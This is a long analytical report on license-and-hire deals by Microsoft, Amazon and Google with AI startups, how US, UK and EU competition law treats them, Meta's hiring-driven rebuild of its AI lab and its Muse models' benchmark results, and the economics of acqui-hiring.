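In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million in its deal with Inflection. Of this, $620 million was for a license and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring of Inflection's staff.

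Inflection was based in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor, so Microsoft could perhaps have hired the team without paying Inflection. Hutchinson explains the license fee as protection for the startup's founders and directors, who have a legal duty to look after the company's interests. If they had left investors with a company without its team, the investors could have sued. A license fee gives the startup money to pass on to investors and lets the board describe the deal as an ordinary sale of rights. Inflection's investors, including the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer, gave up their right to sue.

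Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought the license had more practical value. Its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* concludes that access to Inflection's technology let the team continue its product plans inside Microsoft. This was a real benefit, because engineers can't simply take their old employer's code with them. But $620 million is a lot for a non-exclusive right to technology that would soon be out of date, and much of the fee was probably a settlement with investors. Google's deal with Character.AI fits Hutchinson's explanation even better. She quotes a Wall Street Journal report that people working on AI at Google didn't know what the company would do with the technology it licensed.

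In an ordinary acquisition, founders, employees and investors receive the same price per share. In a license-and-hire deal, the founders and engineers the buyer wants can negotiate their own pay, while everyone else depends on what the startup distributes from the buyer's fee. Hutchinson cites an estimate that Inflection's first investors would get back 1.5 times the $225 million they put in, and that later investors would get back 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. The later investors had put their money in only nine months earlier, so their return would be 14% a year. But some investors had hoped Inflection might one day be worth more than $1 trillion.

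Repaying both groups at those rates would take almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times the license fee. Inflection may still have had enough of its investors' money to make up the difference, or the estimate may not apply to everyone, perhaps because some of the $1.3 billion had come as cloud computing credits instead of cash.

Hutchinson expects investors to ask for better protection in future contracts. They could demand a veto over any deal that has the effect of a sale, or the right to hold an auction when a buyer proposes such a deal. They could also demand a share of the founders' later earnings, as Hollywood talent agents do. These terms would make license-and-hire deals slower and more expensive, and so more like acquisitions.

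### What happened to the four startups

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and date | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 | Google, July 2025 |
| Reported price | $650 million | About $330 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Who moved | Almost the whole team | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others, of roughly 250 |
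| What the startup did next | Sold AI tools to businesses | Continued as a smaller company building software agents | Ran its chatbots, increasingly on other companies' models | Sold itself to another startup within days |

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a sympathetic companion. On March 7, 2024, Inflection introduced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Under a new chief executive, Inflection turned to business customers, and by the end of 2024 it had said it would no longer compete to build the most advanced models.

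Adept wanted to build an agent that could operate ordinary software for its user by clicking and typing. Its chief executive, David Luan, had been vice president of engineering at OpenAI. Investors had put $414 million into the company and, according to Hutchinson, only got their money back.

The founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were former Google employees. According to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, they left in 2021 because Google would not release Meena, a chatbot they had worked on there. Three years later Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to get them back. Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of Character.AI and reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion. Those amounts are exactly 30% and 40% of $2.5 billion, so someone probably calculated them from his estimated stake rather than reporting a disclosed payment.

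Character.AI kept its service and its millions of users, many of them teenagers. Several families sued the company over harm to their children, and they also sued Google, even though it had not bought Character.AI outright. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle a number of these cases.

Windsurf made an AI tool for writing software. OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion, but the deal fell through, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its senior engineers, and licensed its code. Three days later Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought what was left: the product, brand, customers and about 200 employees. Cognition gave all of these employees a financial share in the sale, but within a month it laid off about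 30 and offered the others money to leave.

### Why well-funded startups stopped training frontier models

Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so it did not fail for lack of initial investment. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, cites its $4 billion valuation and describes it as a formidable early competitor rather than a struggling company that needed a buyer. The CMA reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It saw both companies' internal documents and questioned competitors and potential customers, so its evidence is much better than a valuation.

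According to the CMA, Pi was broadly as intelligent and accurate as many of its competitors. But it had a tiny share of UK chatbot visits and, unlike many competitors, could not substantially increase or keep its users. Its emotional intelligence was unusual, but other companies could easily copy it if customers came to want it. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but no potential customer who tried them found anything that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

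A good model was not enough for a startup to raise money for the next, more expensive one, because investors want to see revenue or a clear technical lead first. In 2024, a billion dollars could bring a startup close to the frontier, but only briefly. Adept similarly said, when it announced its deal with Amazon, that continuing to build its own general models would have meant spending much of its time raising money instead of working on its agent.

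Character.AI had plenty of users, but they paid little, and its service required a lot of computing. By the summer of 2024, other companies were offering good models for low prices, and Meta was giving its Llama models away. Character.AI said it saw an advantage in using more of these models alongside its own. A startup whose customers want entertaining characters gains little from training the world's best model.

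Windsurf trained some smaller coding models but had never been a frontier lab, and its heavy reliance on larger labs' models was risky. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced the startup's access to Claude models at short notice.

These founders had reason to accept even if they weren't desperate. An incumbent offered them high pay, far more compute than they could have bought, and freedom from fundraising. DeepMind sold in 2014 for the same reasons, but its founders brought their whole company with them.

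### What the buyers gained

The Inflection deal gave Microsoft a leader and an experienced team to build its own models, the first of which appeared 17 months later. For most of that time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited what the team could train, so the delay is not a fair measure of the people it hired.

Shazeer, as one of Gemini's leaders, had the most prominent role of anyone hired through these deals. Many people regard him as a principal architect of the Gemini models, according to The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. That description can't apply in the same way to Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, which Google released before he returned in August 2024. But he was at Google for Gemini 2.5 and for Gemini 3, with which Google caught up.

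Google had other researchers and its own chips, so it would probably have caught up without Shazeer, but the deal could still have been worth the money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $90 billion on data centers and other capital in 2025. Nobody outside Google can tell whether Shazeer's ideas made that spending more productive, but even a 3% gain would have been worth $2.7 billion in a single year.

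He left for OpenAI in June 2026, after less than two years. Google kept its license, which Quartz (2026) describes as non-exclusive, and whatever he had contributed to Gemini. But one of Google's main competitors now employs someone who knows in detail how Gemini works.

In November 2025, four months after the deal, Google released the Windsurf team's Antigravity, a program in which several AI agents can write software at once. Yet coding was still Google's main weakness in the summer of 2026. Mohan's team knew how to build a good tool around a model, but Google needed a model that was better at coding. A buyer has to know whether it lacks a good tool or a good model. Google could have used the $2.4 billion it spent on the deal to address its shortage of coding data and training more directly.

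Amazon had set up a group to work on AGI in 2023, a year before it hired from Adept. Luan joined that group, and in December 2024 Amazon put him in charge of a new AGI lab in San Francisco. Amazon introduced its first Nova models that month. The people from Adept had been there for only five months, so others must have done most of the work on Nova. The new lab's first product was Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, which Amazon previewed in March 2025. Adept had been trying to build something similar, and the hiring very likely helped Amazon build it sooner.

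Amazon announced a second generation of Nova models in December 2025 and reorganized the whole effort two weeks later. Rohit Prasad, who had led the AGI group from the start, left the company. Pieter Abbeel took over research on frontier models. He had joined Amazon in August 2024 through another license-and-hire deal, with the robotics startup Covariant. Luan left in early 2026, less than two years after he arrived.

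Amazon still did not reach the frontier after the Adept deal. Like Microsoft, it was missing from July's leading group on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best models it offered its cloud customers came from Anthropic. Amazon's own Nova models might have been even weaker without the deal.

### When American law treats a deal as a merger

Companies in the United States must notify the government before making large acquisitions. They must then usually wait 30 days while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice examine the deal, as ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) explains. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents. In 2024 the rule applied, with some exceptions, to deals worth more than $119.5 million.

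The duty to notify depends on what the buyer acquires. It covers voting shares, assets, and controlling interests in partnerships and similar businesses. Employees don't count as assets because a company doesn't own them. An exclusive license can count because it takes rights away from the seller, but a non-exclusive license normally doesn't. This gives the buyer a good reason to accept a non-exclusive license, even though the startup can then license the same technology to competitors. On this reading, Microsoft didn't have to report its deal with Inflection, although the fee was more than five times the threshold.

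A separate rule forbids companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, also warns that the agencies can investigate and challenge deals that companies did not have to report. The firm suggests that companies write down their reasons for not reporting a license-and-hire deal, in case an agency later asks.

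Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main legal test for a challenge, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. NAAG argues that this test suits startups because it concerns future competition. In a 1974 case, the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger because the acquired company had already committed most of its reserves to customers, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete. An AI startup's small sales could instead understate how strong a competitor it may become. In 2023, an appeals court accepted that companies can compete in research before most of them have anything to sell. A challenger would still need to convince a court that hiring people and licensing their technology is an "acquisition."

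The FTC opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, but Hutchinson reports that both seem to have stalled after the change of president. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking closely at whether companies should have reported such deals. In March the FTC and the Department of Justice issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which describes deals that leave a startup in existence but no longer able to compete. The agencies said they were considering new rules to cover these deals, including rules on non-exclusive licenses. The next day, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026), the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared to have no purpose except to avoid reporting.

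Ferguson was less severe when he spoke to MLex (2026) in June. He said billion-dollar deals of this kind made him nervous and the FTC was getting better at finding out about them before they closed. But he also told companies, "You don't need to do this anymore", because his agency would not delay a legal merger. The FTC was still studying whether its powers were enough. Companies therefore face a greater risk of investigation than in 2024, although the reporting rules are much the same.

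### Britain and the European Union

British law gave the CMA more room to review such deals. It can review a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. A group of employees with their know-how can count as an enterprise, even if it isn't a legal entity, as long as the group lets a business activity continue under a new owner. The CMA found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It added that hiring a team might be enough for a review even if the buyer acquired nothing else.

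The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbots, although Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, probably didn't have enough visits to reach the threshold.

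The CMA decided that it could review the deal, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. The formal inquiry took seven weeks, from July 16 to September 4, 2024, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

Although hiring about 70 people could count as a merger, the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, worth more than $13 billion, did not qualify for a merger investigation (CMA, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA did not find that it had since gained control of the lab.

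The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger in substance. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), the Commission called the agreements "a structural change in the market" under the EU's merger rules. But the deal was too small for automatic EU review, so the Commission needed national authorities to refer it, and seven countries had done so. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. All seven countries then withdrew their referrals. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, explained that the deal fell below its thresholds and that it had no power to examine deals below them.

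At least eight EU countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, can review deals that fall below their normal thresholds. In 2025 the Commission encouraged them to use this power for license-and-hire deals. It had already accepted Italy's referral of an ordinary acquisition, the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai. Nvidia sued even though the Commission had cleared the purchase without conditions, according to the law firm Weil. At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral an unlawful attempt to expand the Commission's powers (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). If the judges agree, the Commission will lose its main way of reviewing license-and-hire deals.

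The Commission also planned to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026. These can change how it judges a merger, but changing which mergers automatically come under EU review requires legislation.

### Evasion, or a faster way to put talent to use

Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* that license-and-hire deals let dominant companies absorb competitors without scrutiny. She also expects the deals to damage the way startups work. People accept the risk of joining a startup because they hope to share in the proceeds of a sale. If the founders can leave with a private deal, talented people may prefer a safe job at an incumbent. Fewer employees would also become rich enough to start their own companies. Venture capital funds, which depend on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, would have less reason to invest.

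FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised the possibility that companies hire researchers mainly to keep them from competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Such hiring would preempt competitors without an acquisition. The four deals offer little evidence of this, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all gave the people they hired important work.

Hutchinson argues that the deals can be more efficient than buying a whole company because the money goes to the people the buyer wants. She adds that those people can start work at once, in a field where a year's delay can make a model obsolete. She cites research showing that major American merger investigations now take almost a year on average. NAAG, which takes no side, accepts that licenses can bring a technology to market and that people who change jobs can speed up innovation. Ferguson told MLex that competition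 between language models was so strong that companies were more likely to buy technology to improve their products than to remove a competitor.

It is hard to dispute that companies use these deals to avoid review, since speed and freedom from review are their main advantages over an acquisition. It is less clear that review would have changed the outcome, because the CMA, the only authority to examine one of the four in full, cleared it. Siegel Singh's fear for venture capital has not come true so far. In 2025, after the first three deals, investors put $2 billion each into Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two very young labs led by former OpenAI executives. Her concern about ordinary employees has more support, because at Windsurf their reward depended on a second buyer that appeared only after Google had hired their leaders.

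Future deals may not get through as easily. Inflection's founders were willing to leave because it had few users and lacked business customers, and the CMA concluded for the same reasons that competition would not suffer. A leading lab would have less reason to agree to a takeover by an incumbent, and regulators in all three jurisdictions would have a much stronger case for stopping it. Calling the deal a license would be unlikely to help, especially if several thousand employees moved at once.

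## Meta: a lab rebuilt by hiring from rivals

In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a large research lab, plenty of chips and a well-known family of models, but it was falling behind. That summer it bought almost half of a startup to hire the startup's chief executive, reportedly tried to buy at least three other startups, and hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors. Sixteen months after Meta bought the stake, one of its models ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index.

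### The lab Facebook built for itself

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research lab in December 2013, around the time it lost DeepMind to Google. The lab's first director, Yann LeCun, was a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks that recognize images. He hired researchers in the usual way, and they published most of what they found. They also wrote PyTorch, the software that most AI labs now use to build and train models.

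This lab released the first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, in February 2023, and a separate product group took over the later versions. Meta let other people download the weights, which cost it little because it made its money from advertising. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on many tests. By CSET's count, Meta had bought 14 AI companies by the end of 2023, but none was a frontier lab. Meta had come within months of the frontier mainly through ordinary recruitment.

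Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it postponed and never released. Meta also entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version took second place, but the one Meta had released to the public ranked far lower.

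Some people also accused Meta of training on the test questions, which would let a model memorize the answers. An executive who has since left denied this, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). LeCun, who has also left, later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests.

The failure probably came from a lack of know-how rather than a shortage of chips. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many as xAI used for Grok. But Meta released Llama 4 without a reasoning model, although OpenAI had introduced one in September 2024 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025. Business Insider also found that 11 of the 14 researchers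 named on the first Llama paper had left Meta by May 2025, several of them for the French lab Mistral.

### A stake in Scale AI

That April, Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, for advice. Scale supplies labs with training data that people have written or labeled. The call lasted about 44 minutes, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first point was that a few excellent researchers matter more than a large staff. Zuckerberg was willing to start from scratch, and he wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

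In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and made Wang its first chief AI officer, Fortune (2026) reports. The deal resembled the previous year's license-and-hire deals, except that Meta bought a minority stake instead of a license. Because the stake was non-voting, Meta probably didn't have to report the purchase under American merger rules.

The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion but also made it less valuable, because OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with Scale once a competitor owned nearly half of it. Wang had never led the training of a frontier model, but he had sold data to many of the labs that trained them, so he knew their people and something about their methods. Meta was evidently paying a great deal for his ability to recruit and manage.

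At the end of June, Meta put Wang in charge of a new in-house organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he and Zuckerberg began recruiting for it. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI dilemma*, written at about the time of the deal, had taken the investment as a sign that Meta was moving away from in-house research, which was nearly the opposite of what happened.

### Pay offers, and startups that would not sell

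OpenAI's Sam Altman said that June that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Altman was not a neutral source, because he was trying to keep his staff. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved together from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that they had received $100 million for signing. A few people probably got packages worth about $100 million over several years, but the signing bonuses Altman described remain unconfirmed.

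Newspapers later reported larger sums. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that report inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first but joined Meta in October 2025, and neither side has published the terms. Meta has confirmed only the combined effect of its hiring on its costs. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in July 2025 that pay, driven by technical hires, would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

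Meta also tried to buy whole companies. It approached Perplexity, an AI search company, and then Safe Superintelligence, the lab Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. EMARKETER puts the second offer at $32 billion. Investors had valued the lab at the same amount in April 2025, so the figure may be that valuation rather than Meta's bid. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead. Mira Murati, the head of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly also turned Zuckerberg down before he tried to recruit her staff.

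Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had a product to sell that June, but both could raise billions from investors. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, researchers with cash could keep ownership of their work, though they still lost some colleagues. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Meta got one or more founders from each lab, but not the lab itself, its code or the rest of its team.

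### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new organization released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. Meta kept the model's design and code private (Bloomberg, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026), although Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open.

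Muse Spark was good at understanding images and answering medical questions. It scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult health conversations, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and far ahead of the Anthropic and Google models that Fortune compared. More than 1,000 physicians had helped Meta prepare the training data. But *Life After Llama* notes that the model fell short in coding and in agentic (multi-step) tasks, and Meta acknowledged both weaknesses.

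These strengths and weaknesses match Meta's business. In *Muse Wonder*, a podcast interview, Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint (2026) that Wang had focused on images and video from the start because they matter so much to how people use Meta's services. Google's engineers blamed similar priorities for their lab's weakness in coding.

Version 1.1 followed on July 9. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes major gains in coding and in operating a computer, but the model still trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard. Even so, Meta was one of six labs that month with a model scoring above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index.

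Meta announced on September 2 that, with version 1.3, it had more or less caught up. Wang called the model "competitive" with Claude Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave it 62 points, behind only two Claude models. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) notes that the variant with that score was available only to selected partners. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra entered the index the next day. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists new versions of the index on September 4 and 7.

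Muse Wonder and a stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full, came out on October 12 and scored 52 and 56 on the index. Muse Wonder Full was in the top three, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and only Anthropic had a higher-scoring model than Meta that day. Muse Wonder ranked below GPT-6 Astra, which was sixth with 53, although 刘 (2026), in *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, puts both Meta models in the top three. In Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model".

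### High scores and disappointed users

Some users found Muse Wonder much worse than its scores suggested. 刘 reports that one user spent $14.30 to have it build a scene with a rocket, but preferred what a Kimi model, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had produced for $6.95. An engineer who spent $200 using Muse Wonder to build games and add features to a programming tool thought it was far worse than the best models from the two leading labs. He suspected that Meta had optimized it for the tests, or that a serious technical fault was hurting its performance.

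These are anecdotes, and disappointed users may be more likely to post. The first user also wondered whether a temporary bug was making the model consume so many tokens. But such complaints were bound to get attention after Llama 4, and Meta had evidence to offer in response. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the model's results on the kinds of tasks Meta focused on late in training with its results on other tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, which is some evidence that the larger model has broader abilities. However, Meta chose the tasks and compared the model with its own earlier one, so the result doesn't show whether Muse Wonder is as good as its competitors outside the usual tests.

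Version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, introduced later in October, is a better check because Meta had less opportunity to prepare for its new tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 9, 2026) includes Muse Wonder's score.

| Model | Before version 5 (September–October) | Version 5 (October–November) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 |
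| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 52 | 44 |

Only the gaps within each column are comparable. Muse Wonder was one point behind GPT-6 Astra before the change and 13 points behind after it. The position of Google's model also worsened, but by less. This supports the users, though it doesn't show that Meta trained for the tests. Version 5 gives more weight to coding, which Meta had named as a weakness in April, so a model with real but uneven abilities could also have fallen further behind.

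Muse Wonder Full narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 in a separate Artificial Analysis test of coding agents when it ran in Meta's own coding program, Muse Code, according to 刘. A programmer who uses a Meta model through other software may not get the same results. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) describes the models as competitive on paper but held back by their pricing and Meta's limited support for companies.

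Going into December 2026, Muse Wonder was 21 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, in Artificial Analysis' comparison and only four points above the median model. If Muse Wonder Full still scores about four points higher than the ordinary version, it would score around 48, also well behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Meta is doing better with cheap models. Muse Ember, introduced in November, scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. Muse Wonder scored eight points more than Muse Ember but cost about 50 times as much, at $6.95 a task compared with $0.14. A company that wants to give an assistant to billions of people may care more about Muse Ember than about the top of the index, but Meta's weaker result at the top matters more for AGI.

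### Few researchers, many chips

Zuckerberg attributes the recovery to choosing a small number of very strong people and giving each of them a lot of compute. He told the podcast that the team felt like a startup with the stability and resources of a large company. According to 刘's account of the interview, he also said that Meta had strictly selected some of its best existing employees, as well as recruiting from outside.

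A smaller team can test ideas more reliably because each researcher gets more chips. A test of a new training method on a very small model may be misleading. If 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips equally, each can use 100 at a time. With 100 researchers, each can use 1,000 and test ideas at a scale closer to that of the final model. The smaller team will have fewer ideas, so this works only if its members are good at choosing which ones to test.

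It also takes a great deal of money. Meta's capital expenditure, mostly on data centers and their equipment, was $72.2 billion in 2025. By the summer of 2026 it expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion that year, and in October it raised the lower end to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Some of this pays for Meta's advertising and social networks, not for training models. But executives told the podcast that a single one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run.

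Even the rumored salaries look modest next to these sums. If Meta hired 50 researchers at an average of $100 million each over four years, their pay would total $1.25 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure. The researchers would be worth the money if they made Meta's chips even slightly more productive.

Zuckerberg recalls discussing a commitment of "like $100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025, before he had seen the new models. Li repeatedly warned Wang that a bad model would be terrible for the company's finances. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so outside shareholders could not stop him. Few other incumbents could have made such a bet on an unproven team so quickly.

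### What the people, the chips and the reorganization each contributed

Meta changed its researchers, computing power and organization at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of its recovery came from hiring, though the order of events helps a little.

Muse Spark appeared too early to benefit from most of the 2026 spending. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) estimates that the company's new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute the old methods required. Meta based the estimate on a curve relating compute to performance, which it fitted to a series of small models. Meta's capital spending less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so if the estimate is right, better methods contributed more to Muse Spark than additional chips did.

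Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an average lab would have become about three times as efficient in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Meta's gain was at least three times that. Much of the extra gain probably came from learning what other labs already knew, since Llama 4 was a weak starting point.

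The hired researchers are the obvious source of that knowledge, though they more likely saved Meta time and failed experiments than gave it something it could never have found. Shengjia Zhao, the new lab's chief scientist, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and Trapit Bansal had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Muse Spark is a reasoning model, unlike Llama 4. But Meta could have learned a basic method for building one without them, because DeepSeek had published one. Moonshot AI and Z AI were also in July's leading group, and neither is known to have hired from American labs on a scale close to Meta's.

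Compute played a larger part in Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, its first gigawatt-scale data center, and says it made the model by scaling up the methods behind Muse Spark. Without Prometheus, the same researchers might have produced another good medium-sized model, but probably not one that reached third place.

The reorganization is the hardest to assess. Wang's team could abandon Llama and start again. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organization but spared the new recruits' team. LeCun, who doubted that language models could lead to human-level AI, announced his departure the next month. Zuckerberg might have made some of these changes by promoting existing staff, but he had lost confidence in much of the old organization, and outsiders with no attachment to Llama were probably quicker to replace it than the people responsible for it would have been.

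Apple hired John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, in 2018 to run its own AI work, but without dozens of other specialists or a budget like Meta's. EMARKETER notes that Apple moved him to other projects after persistent delays. Neither one respected leader at Apple nor, before 2025, Meta's 100,000 chips had been enough. Leadership, specialists, money and chips seem to multiply one another's effects, so it makes little sense to credit each with a fixed percentage of the result.

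Meta would very probably have recovered to some extent without the hiring. It had come close to the frontier with Llama 3.1, it had the money and chips, and useful methods were becoming public. Google took 31 months to go from merging its labs to first place with Gemini 3, using mostly its own people. Meta took about half as long to reach third place, though it started later, when there was more published work to learn from. The hiring may have saved it about a year. 刘 quotes Yuchen Jin, an AI entrepreneur who had been skeptical of the spending but now thinks Meta has shown that an elite team with a clear goal can work wonders. Jin's view fairly describes how fast Meta moved, but it leaves out Prometheus.

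### Why catching up was easier than leading

A lab that is behind knows that its goal is achievable, and it can learn which approaches work by hiring people who have already achieved it. But their knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew what OpenAI had learned by then, and the remaining staff have kept learning since. Later hires can update Meta's knowledge only to the day they left. To take the lead, Meta's researchers have to make new discoveries faster than other labs do.

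Muse models have so far stayed near the front only briefly. Muse Spark 1.3 was third for about a day before GPT-6 Astra appeared. Muse Wonder Full reached third place on October 12, but by mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models. This is partly bad timing, since Google also went from tenth place to first within two months. But Google had led the index before, with Gemini 3, and no Muse model has led it.

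Meta can pay for more attempts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, and almost all of it came from advertising. But its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion that quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut. Meta was moving money from its virtual reality business to AI and planned to create a new class of stock to help pay for the rest of its AI spending.

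## The market for AI researchers, and whether bought teams stay

Meta recruited most of its new AI researchers individually or in small groups, while Google bought the whole of DeepMind. Buying a company is an odd way to recruit, because much of the price can go to shareholders who will never work for the buyer, and the people the buyer wanted can still resign. Legal scholars and economists have tried to explain why companies do it anyway. Others have used government records, résumés and patents to find out how long the acquired employees stay.

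### Why pay the shareholders?

Law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky interviewed entrepreneurs, investors and lawyers in Silicon Valley, and argue in *Acqui-hiring* (2013) that custom matters more than law. California lets employees leave for a competitor, so a large company could just offer a startup's engineers jobs. But if the engineers left, their investors would have a nearly worthless company, and the engineers may want money from the same investors for their next one. Coyle listed this concern for reputation first, ahead of loyalty and prestige, in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012). A sale also saves face for investors. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) imagines them boasting that Google's founders "just had to have" a startup, when Google wanted only its engineers.

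Tax may also favor buying a startup over hiring its engineers. At the top federal rates, an engineer keeps 63% of extra pay but 80% of a long-term gain on shares. To leave her with $6.3 million, a buyer has to pay $10 million in salary but only about $7.9 million for her shares. This advantage is easily lost, because the buyer also has to pay the other shareholders. If outside investors own a quarter of the startup, the total price is $10.5 million, more than the salary. The buyer can also deduct salaries from its taxable profit, but not the price of shares. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) say in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* that shifting pay into a purchase price for tax reasons may not be legal.

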